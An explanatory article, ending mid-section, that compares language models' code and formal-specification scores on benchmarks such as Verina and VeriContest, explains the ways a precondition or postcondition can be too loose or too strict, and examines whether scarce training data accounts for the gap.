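# Why language models write working code more reliably than sound and complete formal specifications

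## What a formal specification is, and when it is sound and complete

A formal specification states in logic which inputs a program must accept and which outputs are correct for them. Programmers usually record this information less precisely, in English, examples or tests. A machine can check a program against a formal specification for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Such checking takes a lot of expert labour, and for decades engineers mostly reserved it for safety-critical software.

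Large language models have revived interest in formal specification. They now produce code faster than people can review it, and a specification would let a machine do part of the reviewing. But someone still has to write the specification, and models are much worse at that than at writing the program. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, the best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. The four main candidate explanations are that models have seen few specifications in training, that specifications demand more mathematical reasoning than code does, that models have no good way of checking them, and that benchmarks score them more harshly. Weighing these explanations requires some care about what "correct specification" means, because researchers use the term differently.

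### Code, specification and proof

A model can be asked separately for code, a specification, and a proof for the same problem. The code is the program that runs. The specification consists of a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. The proof is a machine-checkable argument that the code meets the specification.

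*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) poses these requests separately for 189 small tasks. It uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker, for the code, specifications and proofs. For each task, the model receives an English description and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output).

In one of the simpler tasks, a function takes an array of integers `s` and an index `k` and must return the array without the element at position `k`. Elements before that position keep their positions, and elements after it move one place to the left. Positions count from zero, so removing the element at index 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5].

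The code is a single line, `s.eraseIdx! k`, which calls a library function that does exactly this. The precondition is just as short: `k < size(s)`, since there has to be an element at position `k`. The postcondition relates the result `r` to the inputs in three clauses:

1. `size(r) = size(s) − 1`. The result is one element shorter.
2. `r[i] = s[i]` for every `i < k`. The elements before position `k` are unchanged.
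3. `r[i] = s[i + 1]` for every `i` from `k` to the end of `r`. The later elements have each moved one place left.

Any program that produces the right array satisfies these clauses, whether it calls the library or copies the elements across one at a time, because the clauses don't specify how to remove an element. The one-line program also uses `eraseIdx!`, which someone else has already defined, while the postcondition has to describe that function's effect position by position.

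A sound and complete specification can be short, so length alone does not explain why models have difficulty writing one. In Verina, the median reference specification (the one written or approved for the benchmark) is 4 lines long, compared with 9 for the code. VeriContest has harder problems, with medians of 26 lines of specification, 33 of code and 94 of proof.

### What a verifier establishes

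A verifier is a program that checks whether code satisfies a specification. Verus, which Lattuada, Hance and colleagues introduced in *Verus* (2023), does this for programs in Rust, a language common in low-level systems software. The programmer writes preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and Verus passes the resulting logical obligations to an automatic solver, often with hints from the programmer. If the check succeeds, the code satisfies the specification in every possible execution. In Lean, the person or model supplies an explicit proof or uses automation to construct one. Either way, the proof must be accepted by what Lean's reference manual describes as a minimal kernel, which only checks proofs.

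When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the specification of the function being called and ignores its code. In an example from the Verus guide, a function multiplies a small number by eight, but Verus cannot prove that calling it with 10 returns 80 until the programmer adds a postcondition saying that the result is eight times the input. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that arises when a postcondition is too weak. Suppose a function returns the largest element of an array, but its postcondition requires only a result at least as large as every element. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], that postcondition permits 100. The function never returns 100, but the verifier cannot prove, in any code that calls it, that the result came from the array.

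So a successful check shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification captures what the user intended. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) points out that the guarantee is useful only if the specification captures that intent. Lean's manual likewise lists increasingly strict checks on a proof, but even after the strictest one, the user must still look for mistakes in the statement being proved.

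Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a specification, code and proof for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. The model wrote a correct binary search, but the specification's postcondition required only that the result have two entries, and its precondition did not require the array to be sorted. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, so neither check revealed that the specification was nearly empty. In the extreme case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that almost any program satisfies it. Huang and colleagues give the shortest example, `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

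People who work in formal methods call a program "correct" when it satisfies its specification. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called `inc` that subtracts one from its input. `inc` is provably correct if its specification requires only that it take an integer and return an integer.

Verification is still useful despite these limits. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent attacked a compression program that other agents had written and verified in Lean. Across 105 million runs on hostile inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and a memory bug in Lean's own runtime, whose correctness every Lean proof relies on.

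### Too loose and too strict

Suppose a model, asked to specify the array task, produces only the clause about length. With [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2, any four integers satisfy the postcondition, including [2, 2, 4, 5] and [0, 0, 0, 0]. A program that ignores `k` and always drops the last element would pass verification. This postcondition is too loose because it accepts outputs it should reject. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives an example of the same fault in a sorting task, where a postcondition constrains the length of the sorted list but not its contents.

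Suppose that the postcondition is correct but the precondition reads `k < size(s) − 1`. This precondition is too strict because it rejects the last position, such as position 4 in an array of five elements, although the description allows removing the element there. Ye and colleagues give this example, and they also found that OpenAI's o4-mini made the same kind of mistake. The task was to return the `k` most frequent numbers in a list, where `k` may be as large as the number of distinct elements. The model required `k` to be strictly smaller, so its precondition rejects the valid input of the list [5] with `k` = 1.

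A precondition can also be too loose, and a postcondition too strict. The precondition `k < size(s) + 1` is too loose because it admits position 5 in an array whose last position is 4. The postcondition is too strict if its second clause covers `i ≤ k` instead of `i < k`. In the running example, position 2 of the result would then have to hold both 3 and 4, so every output would fail, including the correct one.

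A single postcondition can have both faults. Ye and colleagues found that o4-mini overlooked a special case in a task asking for the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number, where the agreed answer for 0 is 0. For an input of 0, its postcondition rejected the correct answer, 0, and accepted 2.

Making a precondition stricter has the opposite effect from making a postcondition stricter. Wrong programs can verify if the postcondition is too loose or the precondition is too strict. For example, if the precondition rules out `k` pointing at the last element, a program can handle that case wrongly and still verify. Correct programs can fail to verify if the postcondition is so strict that it rejects their outputs, or if the precondition is so loose that it includes inputs they never had to handle. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* notes that overly loose preconditions produce spurious bug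 reports.

To say exactly when a model's specification is right, one needs something to compare it with. The ideal would be the user's intention, but as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, only the user knows that, so no program can check the match. Many benchmarks therefore compare the model's specification with the reference. Write `P` and `Q` for the reference precondition and postcondition, `P′` and `Q′` for the model's, `x` for the inputs and `y` for the output. Ye and colleagues require four implications to hold for all `x` and `y`:

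| Implication | In plain words | What is wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| `P(x) ⇒ P′(x)` | The model's precondition accepts every input it should. | Precondition too strict |
| `P′(x) ⇒ P(x)` | The model's precondition accepts no input it shouldn't. | Precondition too loose |
| `P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y)` | On a valid input, every output that the model's postcondition accepts is right. | Postcondition too loose |
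| `P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y)` | On a valid input, the model's postcondition accepts every right output. | Postcondition too strict |

`P(x)` appears in both conditions on the postcondition because outputs matter only for inputs that the program has to handle. `P(x)` is the reference precondition, not the model's, so an error in the model's precondition does not also count against its postcondition.

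### Two words with several meanings

Researchers call a specification with none of these faults "sound and complete", but they differ on what each word means on its own. Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it rejects every incorrect program and complete if it accepts every correct one. Xie and colleagues reverse the terms, calling a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it and complete if only correct programs do. Agarwal and colleagues define the terms by inputs and outputs rather than programs, so for them "unsound" always means too loose and "incomplete" always means too strict.

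| Fault | Ye and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | unsound | incomplete | incomplete |
| Precondition too loose | incomplete | unsound | unsound |
| Postcondition too loose | unsound | incomplete | unsound |
| Postcondition too strict | incomplete | unsound | incomplete |

The precondition `k < size(s) − 1` is thus unsound by one benchmark's definition and incomplete by another's. Huang and colleagues use the terms as VeriContest does, though they measure a specification against an existing program, including its bugs, rather than against what anyone intended. Richter and Wehrheim (2025) also follow VeriContest's usage in *Beyond Postconditions*, where a specification is sound if its violations point to real bugs. Dai and colleagues instead call a specification sound if it allows only intended behaviour, which matches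 Verina's usage for postconditions.

Each convention is coherent, but "soundness" scores from different papers may measure opposite things. The terms "too loose" and "too strict" avoid this problem, as does the full phrase "sound and complete", which under every convention means neither too loose nor too strict.

### Positive tests, negative tests and pass@1

Benchmarks rely heavily on two kinds of test. A positive test pairs a valid input with a correct output, such as the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and index 2 with the output [1, 2, 4, 5]. A negative test pairs a valid input with a wrong output. For the array task, Ye and colleagues supply three wrong outputs, each of which breaks one clause of the postcondition: [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before the removed one, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes an element after it. They also count invalid inputs, such as a request to remove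 index 5, as negative tests and use them to check the precondition.

Code needs only positive tests, because a program gives one answer per input and the evaluator checks whether it is right. A specification accepts or rejects answers produced elsewhere, so it must be tested on wrong answers as well as right ones. Positive tests can show that a postcondition is too strict, but `ensures true` would pass all of them. Negative tests are needed to show that a postcondition is too loose. The length-only postcondition, for instance, rejects [1, 2, 4] but accepts the other two wrong outputs. Catching looseness also takes more tests. The median task has 5 positive and 12 negative tests in Verina, and about 270 positive and 2,600 negative tests in VeriContest.

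Both benchmarks report their main results as pass@1, the share of tasks that a model gets right in a single attempt. Ye and colleagues estimate it from five answers per task, while Xie and colleagues use one. A program counts as right if it passes all its positive tests (in VeriContest, within one second each). A specification counts as right only if both halves are neither too loose nor too strict, so writing `<` instead of `≤` once can make a model fail the whole task.

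## How far specification scores fall below code scores

Verina and VeriContest each test the same models on writing code and specifications for the same problems, so they directly measure the gap between the two scores. For the best model, the gap is 20 percentage points on Verina and 40 on VeriContest. Across all models, it ranges from slightly below zero to 82 points, partly because of the models and partly because of how the tests are designed.

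### Verina: small tasks in Lean

Ye and colleagues took their 189 tasks from three sources. They translated 49 by hand from elementary Python exercises that earlier researchers had solved and verified in Dafny, an older verification language. Another 59 come from a collection of textbook-style Dafny programs, which OpenAI's o3-mini translated and the researchers corrected. Students on a theorem-proving course contributed the other 81, picking problems from sites such as LeetCode and formalising them in Lean. The researchers rewrote any description that was too short or ambiguous to determine the specification.

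Each of the ten models saw the description, the signature and two worked examples from outside the benchmark. It answered five times and could not compile an answer and correct it. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 72.6% on code, 52.3% on specifications and 4.9% on proofs. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, which dates from April 2025, but the pattern across models is still informative. The table gives pass@1, in percent, for five of the ten.

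| Model | Code | Specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.6 | 52.3 | 20.3 |
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 51.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.4 | 42.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 45.0 | −8.5 |

On Verina, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on specifications than on code. 62.9% of its programs did not compile as Lean, and only 0.6% compiled and then failed a test. For o3 the figures were 25.8% and 1.6%, so about 98% of the o3 programs that compiled were correct. Both models failed mostly at writing valid Lean, not at working out what the program should do. Verina's code scores therefore understate how well the models program in common languages, and the gap between code and specification scores is probably larger for a developer who wants the code in Python or Rust.

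Ye and colleagues also counted how often a model got both the code and the specification right for the same task, which o3 did 41.2% of the time. If its success on code (72.6%) were unrelated to its success on specifications (52.3%), the figure would be about 38%, so o3 was only slightly more likely to specify a task correctly when it could also program it. This is weak evidence about how closely the two skills are related, because many of the code failures were failures to compile.

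### VeriContest: contest problems in Rust

VeriContest is larger and harder, and it uses newer models. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites where programmers practise and compete. They dropped 2,294, mostly because a solution needed a language feature or data structure that Verus does not support, such as decimal arithmetic or a priority queue. Experts wrote the specification, code and proof by hand for the first 91 problems. For the rest, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex produced drafts, and at least two experts reviewed each one. The researchers dropped another 354 problems that the agent and expert together could not verify within about 40 minutes. That left 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces.

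This filtering made the benchmark easier. LeetCode rates 24% of the problems in the original pool as hard, but only 8% of those that remained. For every remaining problem, an agent and a few experts wrote a specification and proved code against it in under an hour. So the specifications that models failed to write were possible to write, and scores on unfiltered contest problems might well be lower.

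For the specification task, a model received the problem description, some starter code and one worked example in Verus, and had to return only the specification. For the code task, it received the same kind of prompt and had to return an efficient Rust program. It had one attempt at each, without tools or error messages. The table gives the results in percent, ordered by code score. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets reflect the choice of problems, but not the variation between repeated answers from the same model.

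| Model | Code | Specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51 (96.5–98.4) | 57.16 (54.2–60.2) | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43 (94.1–96.7) | 27.24 (24.6–30.0) | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14 (92.6–95.5) | 22.56 (20.1–25.1) | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84 (92.2–95.3) | 17.30 (15.0–19.7) | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.05 (90.4–93.6) | 12.13 (10.1–14.2) | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.90 (81.6–86.2) | 7.85 (6.3–9.5) | 76 |
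| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50 (80.1–84.8) | 0.40 (0.1–0.8) | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.21 (79.8–84.5) | 9.74 (8.0–11.6) | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.08 (50.0–56.2) | 22.66 (20.1–25.3) | 30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.34 (40.3–46.4) | 3.68 (2.6–4.9) | 40 |

The gap is far too large to come from which problems the researchers happened to choose. GPT-5.5 failed on 25 of the 1,006 problems when it wrote code and on 431 when it wrote specifications. The five models with the highest code scores all score between 92% and 98% on code, but their specification scores range from 12% to 57%. GPT-5.5's 57% is more than twice the next highest specification score.

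GPT-5.5's lead may be partly inflated because a model from the same company drafted most of the reference specifications, and related models may resolve an unclear description in the same way. But GPT-5.4 mini also comes from that company and scored only 7.85%, so the advantage can't be very large on its own. If GPT-5.5 did benefit, the true gap between its code and specification scores is wider than 40 points.

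The gap is 20 points in Verina and 40 in VeriContest, but the benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain the increase. They therefore do not show that the gap has grown since 2025. Verina's code and specifications are both in Lean, which held down the code scores. VeriContest's code is in Rust, a widely used language, while its specifications are in Verus's own notation. VeriContest's problems are also harder, and the models tested were different.

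### Models that change places

In VeriContest, the models rank in mostly the same order on writing specifications as on writing code, as they should if specifications were just a harder test of the same ability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come first and second on both tasks, and 36 of the 45 pairs of models keep their order. But several of the nine reversals are large.

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Gemini 3 Flash by 39 points on code (92.05% against 53.08%) but loses to it by more than 10 on specifications (12.13% against 22.66%). Gemini 3 Flash also scores lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on code but higher on specifications, and it scores about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro on specifications despite trailing it by 41 points on code. Qwen 3.6 writes correct code almost twice as often as GLM-4.7-Flash, yet it produced only 4 correct specifications against GLM's 37. In six of the nine pairs of models whose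 order reverses between the two tasks, the confidence intervals do not overlap on either task. The other three pairs, which include GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are nearly tied on at least one task.

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for most of this. The rank correlation between the code and specification columns, where 1 would mean an identical order, is 0.67 for all ten models and 0.92 without Gemini 3 Flash. The anomaly may be its code score of 53%, which perhaps understates how well it programs. The code prompt asked for Rust that Verus could later verify, and models given Verus material often copied its special number types into executable code, where they are illegal. When Xie and colleagues supplied a specification in place of the description, 99.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures were syntax errors.

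Even so, that cannot explain Qwen 3.6, which writes good code but almost never writes good specifications. Rankings also reverse on Verina, where Gemini 2.5 Flash trails GPT-4.1 by 20 points on code but leads it by 2 on specifications. Xie and colleagues conclude that coding ability helps with specifications but does not guarantee good ones, which seems right. Any explanation of the gap has to account for models such as Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which have nearly equal code scores but differ by a factor of more than 20 on specifications.

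### Length does not explain the gap

Length can explain little of the gap, because the reference specifications are usually shorter than the programs and so offer fewer places to go wrong (at the median, 4 lines against 9 in Verina and 26 against 33 in VeriContest). For a rough calculation, suppose that every VeriContest problem had the median length and that mistakes fell on lines at random. GPT-5.5's 97.5% on 33-line programs would then mean about one mistake in every 1,300 lines, and at that rate it would get 26-line specifications right 98% of the time. Its actual 57% means about one mistake in every 46 lines. The same calculation for o3 on Verina predicts 87% for specifications, but o3 scored 52.3%.

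The calculation uses the length of the reference answers, which may differ from the length of what the models wrote, and it assumes that mistakes fall at random, which real mistakes do not. The longest specification in Verina is also longer than the longest program, at 62 lines compared with 38. But specifications are usually shorter than programs, so no reasonable adjustment would make length explain why they score forty points lower.

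A line of specification may well be harder to get right than a line of code because of what it has to state. In the VeriContest problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, a standard program runs two binary searches, and the second is almost a copy of the first. The reference specification takes about 30 lines. Its precondition limits the length of the array, the size of its elements and the size of the number sought, and requires the array to be sorted. Its postcondition needs separate clauses for a number that is absent, for the first position and for the last. Leaving out any one of the input limits makes the precondition too loose and fails the whole task.

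### Evidence from outside programming puzzles

Contest problems come with careful descriptions and a single right answer for most inputs. Real software often has neither, and there is less evidence about how far specification scores fall below code scores for it, partly because few researchers have compared the two.

In *OSVBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models on writing specifications for Hyperkernel, a small operating-system kernel built for verification. A kernel is the core program that manages memory, processes and hardware. Each of the 245 tasks concerns one system call, a request from an ordinary program to the kernel. The model had to specify, in a restricted form of Python, how the call changes the kernel's state. The prompt was 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and included a description of the call, its code, the assumptions behind the verification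 and five worked examples. In 196 of the tasks, the researchers had planted bugs in the code so that a model could not safely copy the code's behaviour into the specification.

The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, got 55.10% of the specifications right, and 63.27% when the code it was given was correct. All five models that Li and colleagues tested without the worked examples scored zero. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o1 scored 23.67%, while its GPT-4o, which reasons less before answering, scored 38.78%. The researchers suspect that long chains of reasoning work poorly with such long prompts. Error messages from the verifier helped a little. GPT-4o repaired 14.67% of its wrong specifications in a first round and 1.56% of the remainder in a second.

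OSVBench shows that specifications for real systems were hard for the 12 models tested. The models were not asked to write the system calls themselves, so there is no code score to compare with the 55%. All 12 date from early 2025 or before, and newer models would probably do better.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gave existing Python programs to a coding agent, a model that can run tools and revise its work. The agent had an hour per program to produce a Lean version with tests, theorems about the program's behaviour, and proofs. The theorems serve as the specification. The main results cover short exercises, classical algorithms, standard-library functions and examples from a computer-security course.

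Two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote only files that Lean accepted as well formed, but their theorems had little in common with those that human curators had written for the same programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average match was 0.102 for Codex and 0.098 for Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.105 when given a single prompt and no tools, although Lean accepted only 31% of its files. The agent's hour with the compiler therefore raised the share of well-formed files from 31% to 100% without measurably improving how closely the theorems matched the curators'.

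The 0.10 is an average similarity rating, not the share of specifications that were right. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote the theorems in Claude Code and in the single-prompt run, so its ratings may be biased towards its own work. Miranda and colleagues found only moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.61) between human raters and a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but this does not establish how reliable the Sonnet ratings are. The ratings could also miss true and useful theorems that the curators had not thought of. The comparison between Claude Code and the single prompt is more trustworthy than the absolute level, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote both sets of theorems and the same judge rated them against the same references.

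*SWE-Proof* (2026), which uses issues from real code repositories, is the nearest thing to a paired comparison on professional software. On 242 of the larger issues, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working fix 61.2% of the time when told where in the repository the change belonged. When it had to write a specification for the change instead, an audit designed to find faults accepted 31.0% of its attempts for Nagini, a verifier for Python, and 49.2% in Lean. This gap of 12 to 30 points is smaller than the one in VeriContest, mainly because the code score is much lower. Fixing a large repository is hard even with a hint about where to look. The two scores were also measured differently, with tests for the fixes and an audit for the specifications. When the agent had to construct its own specification as part of fixing an issue, its fix rate fell about ten points below the baseline.

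### Newer models, and models with tools

Models in VeriContest got one attempt and no tools, which is not how people now use them. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) let three agents use Lean's compiler and search its libraries while they worked on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems adapted from Python exercises. Each agent got a minimal prompt and a single run, and every specification compiled. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that was a valid reading of the description for 91.3% of the problems, GPT-5.4 for 84.5% and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 for 75.2%.

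That is far above the 27% that the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored on VeriContest, but the problems are easier, the agents had tools, and the standard was different. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was "valid", and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. When Sosso and colleagues required a proof that the specification was equivalent to the reference, the three scores fell to 36.6%, 30.4% and 21.1%, partly because many of the references were faulty. So on simple problems, a capable agent's specification score can be close to a good code score or less than half of it, depending on how correctness is judged.

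Specification scores on Verina have risen since o3's 52.3%. *Eliciting Specifications* (October 2026) reports that models writing a specification in one attempt got between 59.3% and 63.5% of the 189 tasks right, but it gives no code scores for comparison. Code scores have very likely risen too, so the higher specification scores do not show that the gap has narrowed. In *Beyond Type-checking* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes specifications for Verina and CLEVER, but the paper uses them to compare evaluation methods.

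No benchmark appears to have published both code and specification scores for any model released since August 2026. In November, *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) still cited GPT-5.5's result on VeriContest's LeetCode problems as the strongest published score for producing specification, code and proof together. The 40-point gap between GPT-5.5's code and specification scores is therefore the most recent direct measurement for a leading model, though several models have since surpassed GPT-5.5.

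## The view that scarce training data explains the gap

The simplest explanation of the gap is that language models write best what they have seen most, and their training text contains far more code than formal specification. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* that real codebases rarely contain formal specifications because writing them takes a lot of work, so models have little to learn from. Xie and colleagues make a similar argument about VeriContest. Models have seen many programming problems stated in English with solutions, but few specifications paired with code that satisfies them.

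This view can also explain why models with similar code scores differ so much on specifications. Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash may have had different amounts of formal material in their training data. If the view is right, models should have trouble reading specifications as well as writing them, and their mistakes should resemble patterns from languages more common in their training data. Above all, training models on more specifications should narrow the gap.

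### How much there is to learn from

The clearest figure for scarcity is for TLA+, a language that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft have used to specify distributed systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) puts its public corpus at a few hundred modules, compared with millions of samples of C, Python and Java in standard training data. The main public source, the TLA+ Foundation's collection of examples, holds 205 specifications from 98 projects.

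For Rust, the evidence is less direct. The Stack, a large public collection of source code, contains 2,664,230 Rust files. Xie and colleagues measured how much of VeriContest's reference material already appears in those files, but did not count how many of the files include Verus specifications. They split each reference answer into tokens (here names, numbers and punctuation marks) and calculated what share of its ten-token sequences occurs in the corpus.

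| Reference answer | Average share of sequences found | Longest matching stretch | Answers with over half found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.1% | 96 tokens | 83 of 1,006 |
| Specification | 6.1% | 44 tokens | 0 of 1,006 |
| Proof | 0.7% | 37 tokens | 0 of 1,006 |

GPT-5.5's scores fall in the same order, with proofs lowest at 13.8%. That fits the scarcity view, but the overlap figures are weak evidence for it. Xie and colleagues collected them to check whether models could have memorised the benchmark, not to count existing specifications. The Stack dates from 2022, the year before Lattuada and colleagues published the paper introducing Verus, so it probably contains very little Verus. The models in VeriContest came out in 2025 and 2026 and could have learned from much newer material.

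The measure also depends heavily on wording. A condition on an array called `nums` does not match the same condition on an array called `values`. Programs have this problem too, but they contain many stock phrases, such as loop headers, that match anyway. A specification can therefore have a low overlap score even when its logic appears many times in the training data.

Verina shows that code can keep its advantage without any overlap. Ye and colleagues searched all of The Stack, about 550 million files, for ten-token sequences from Verina's Lean solutions and found none, yet o3 scored 20 points higher on code than on specifications. Models presumably know the algorithms from other languages and only have to express them in Lean. A defender of the scarcity view can reply that models can't do the same for specifications, because specifications are rare in every language. This version of the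 view is stronger, but it concerns how rarely models see specifications of any kind, and overlap with Rust files is weak evidence about that.

Models can also become fluent in a language that makes up a small share of their training data. Rust accounts for only about half a percent of the files in The Stack, if the counts of Rust files and total files come from comparable versions of the dataset, yet the best models write Rust almost perfectly. Millions of files may be enough whatever their share of the total, and Rust has a lot in common with more popular languages.

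### Writing code from a specification

If models are unfamiliar with specifications, they should struggle with both using and writing them. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving models VeriContest's reference specifications and asking them to write the programs. In one version of the task, the specification replaced the English description, and in another, the model received both. The table gives the percentage of correct programs for five of the ten models.

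| Model | Description only | Both | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51 | 84.49 | 77.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43 | 80.62 | 77.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14 | 89.86 | 80.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84 | 83.80 | 82.01 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50 | 51.59 | 43.94 |

All ten models did best with the description alone and worst with the specification alone. The drop between the two ranges from 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 39 for Qwen 3.6. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which contains many English problem statements but few specifications.

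The middle column, where the model receives both inputs, is surprising because the model could ignore the specification and work from the description alone. GPT-5.5 lost 20 points when the specification replaced the description, and putting the description back recovered only 7 of them. Adding a correct specification to the description therefore lowered its score by 13 points.

Part of that loss comes from models copying Verus's number types, `int` and `nat`, into executable code, which stops a program from compiling even when its algorithm is right. Models also wrote slow programs. Specifications often contain a condition that something holds for every position in an array, or that some suitable position exists, and a model can translate this literally into a search through every possibility. Given both the description and the specification, Claude Opus 4.7 exceeded the one-second limit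 on 42 problems and GPT-5.5 on 24. Such timeouts were negligible with the description alone.

Copied types and slow programs explain only some of the failures. Given both the description and the specification, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 195 problems. About 68 of these failures were syntax errors and 42 were timeouts, which leaves about 85 programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. With the description alone, it failed only 46 problems for any reason, so adding a correct specification led to at least 39 more wrong answers. Perhaps the model tried to follow the specification and misread it, which would fit the scarcity view, but Xie and colleagues did not establish the cause.

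Other results in the same experiment are harder to explain by scarce training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct code from 82% of the reference specifications but wrote a correct specification for only 17% of the problems. Qwen 3.6 wrote working programs from 44% of the specifications but could write almost no correct specifications itself. These models evidently understand much of a notation they cannot write reliably, although they may sometimes have recognized the problem from a familiar function name. GPT-5.5 wrote more than three times as many correct specifications as Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly worse at writing code from the reference specifications. If both skills depended on a general familiarity with specifications, the model that was best at writing them should also have been among the best at coding from them.

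### Why a specification helped in Verina

In Verina, by contrast, code scores rose consistently across models when Ye and colleagues gave them the reference specification alongside the description. They had worded the specifications so that a model could not simply reuse them as programs, and they conclude that the models must have understood them.

The most important difference is probably the language. Verina's specifications and programs are both in Lean, where the types in a specification are also legal in a program. A model can therefore copy `Nat` from a Lean precondition into its code, whereas copying `nat` from Verus into executable Rust breaks the program. Most of the code failures in Verina were failures to write valid Lean, so a correct specification may have helped partly by showing the model Lean that compiles for the task, rather than by improving its understanding of the task.

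Verina's code scores also had more room to rise, and its specifications are much shorter than VeriContest's. Specifications in themselves therefore do not seem to confuse models. The harm in VeriContest comes at least partly from having to distinguish Verus from executable Rust. Scarce data could explain that difficulty, since few public files mix the two, but the difficulty is narrower than not knowing how to say what a program should do.

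### TLA+ and models specialised for code

TLA+ is a further test because so little of it is public. A TLA+ specification describes a whole system's possible starting states and steps, rather than the inputs and outputs of one function. Bisharat and colleagues asked 30 models to write such specifications from the English comments in existing ones. They ran 25 open-weight models on 26 test specifications with four kinds of prompt, and five proprietary models with one. A parser checked the syntax, and a model checker then explored the reachable states of a finite version of the system.

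Even with the best kind of prompt for syntax, which included three worked examples, only 26.6% of the open-weight models' attempts parsed. With the best kind for model checking, which added instructions on each part of a specification, only 8.6% passed. Many mistakes looked like conventions carried over from elsewhere, as the scarcity view predicts. Semicolons, which C and Java use but TLA+ does not, appeared in up to 12.6% of the files, depending on the prompt. Models also used mathematical symbols in place of the plain-text operators that the parser requires.

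Models specialised for code did no better than general ones. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Granite each produced at most 5 files that parsed out of 26, whereas the general-purpose Qwen3 30B produced 23. Bisharat and colleagues argue that heavy training on C, Java and Python harmed the specialised models by teaching them habits that are wrong in TLA+.

The safer conclusion is that extra training on ordinary code did not help with TLA+, not that it hurt. The successful general models were mostly much larger than the code models, and the difference largely disappears among models of similar size. On the prompt with worked examples, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B, a reasoning model, each wrote one file that parsed, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote six. The stray semicolons were not limited to code models, since QwQ, another reasoning model, put them in 35% of its files on the same prompt. The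 results still suggest that more code alone will not produce better specifications.

GPT-5 had the same few hundred public modules to learn from. All 26 of its specifications parsed, but only 7 passed the model checker. So a strong model can learn the syntax of a rare language from limited material and still have trouble writing specifications that work. The figure of 7 may be too low, because no open-weight model passed the checker on the same prompt, and Bisharat and colleagues classify 97% of those failures as faults in the testing environment. The study also has no matching code task, so it does not measure the size of the gap for TLA+.

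### Training on specifications

The most direct test of this view is to train a model on more specifications and see whether the gap narrows. Ye and colleagues came close to doing this in the VeriSpecGen study. They could not find enough specifications, so they generated them. They translated 11,981 of 12,901 competitive-programming problems from Python into Lean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to write a specification for each translated problem, repeatedly testing and repairing its drafts, and succeeded on 6,842.

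The researchers made three training sets from these successes. The smallest contains only the 6,842 descriptions, each with its finished specification. The full set has 343,827 examples and also covers intermediate steps, such as listing the requirements in a description, constructing tests, and repairing a faulty clause. The third set has 121,531 examples and leaves out those about constructing tests. None of the sets was designed to teach models to write programs.

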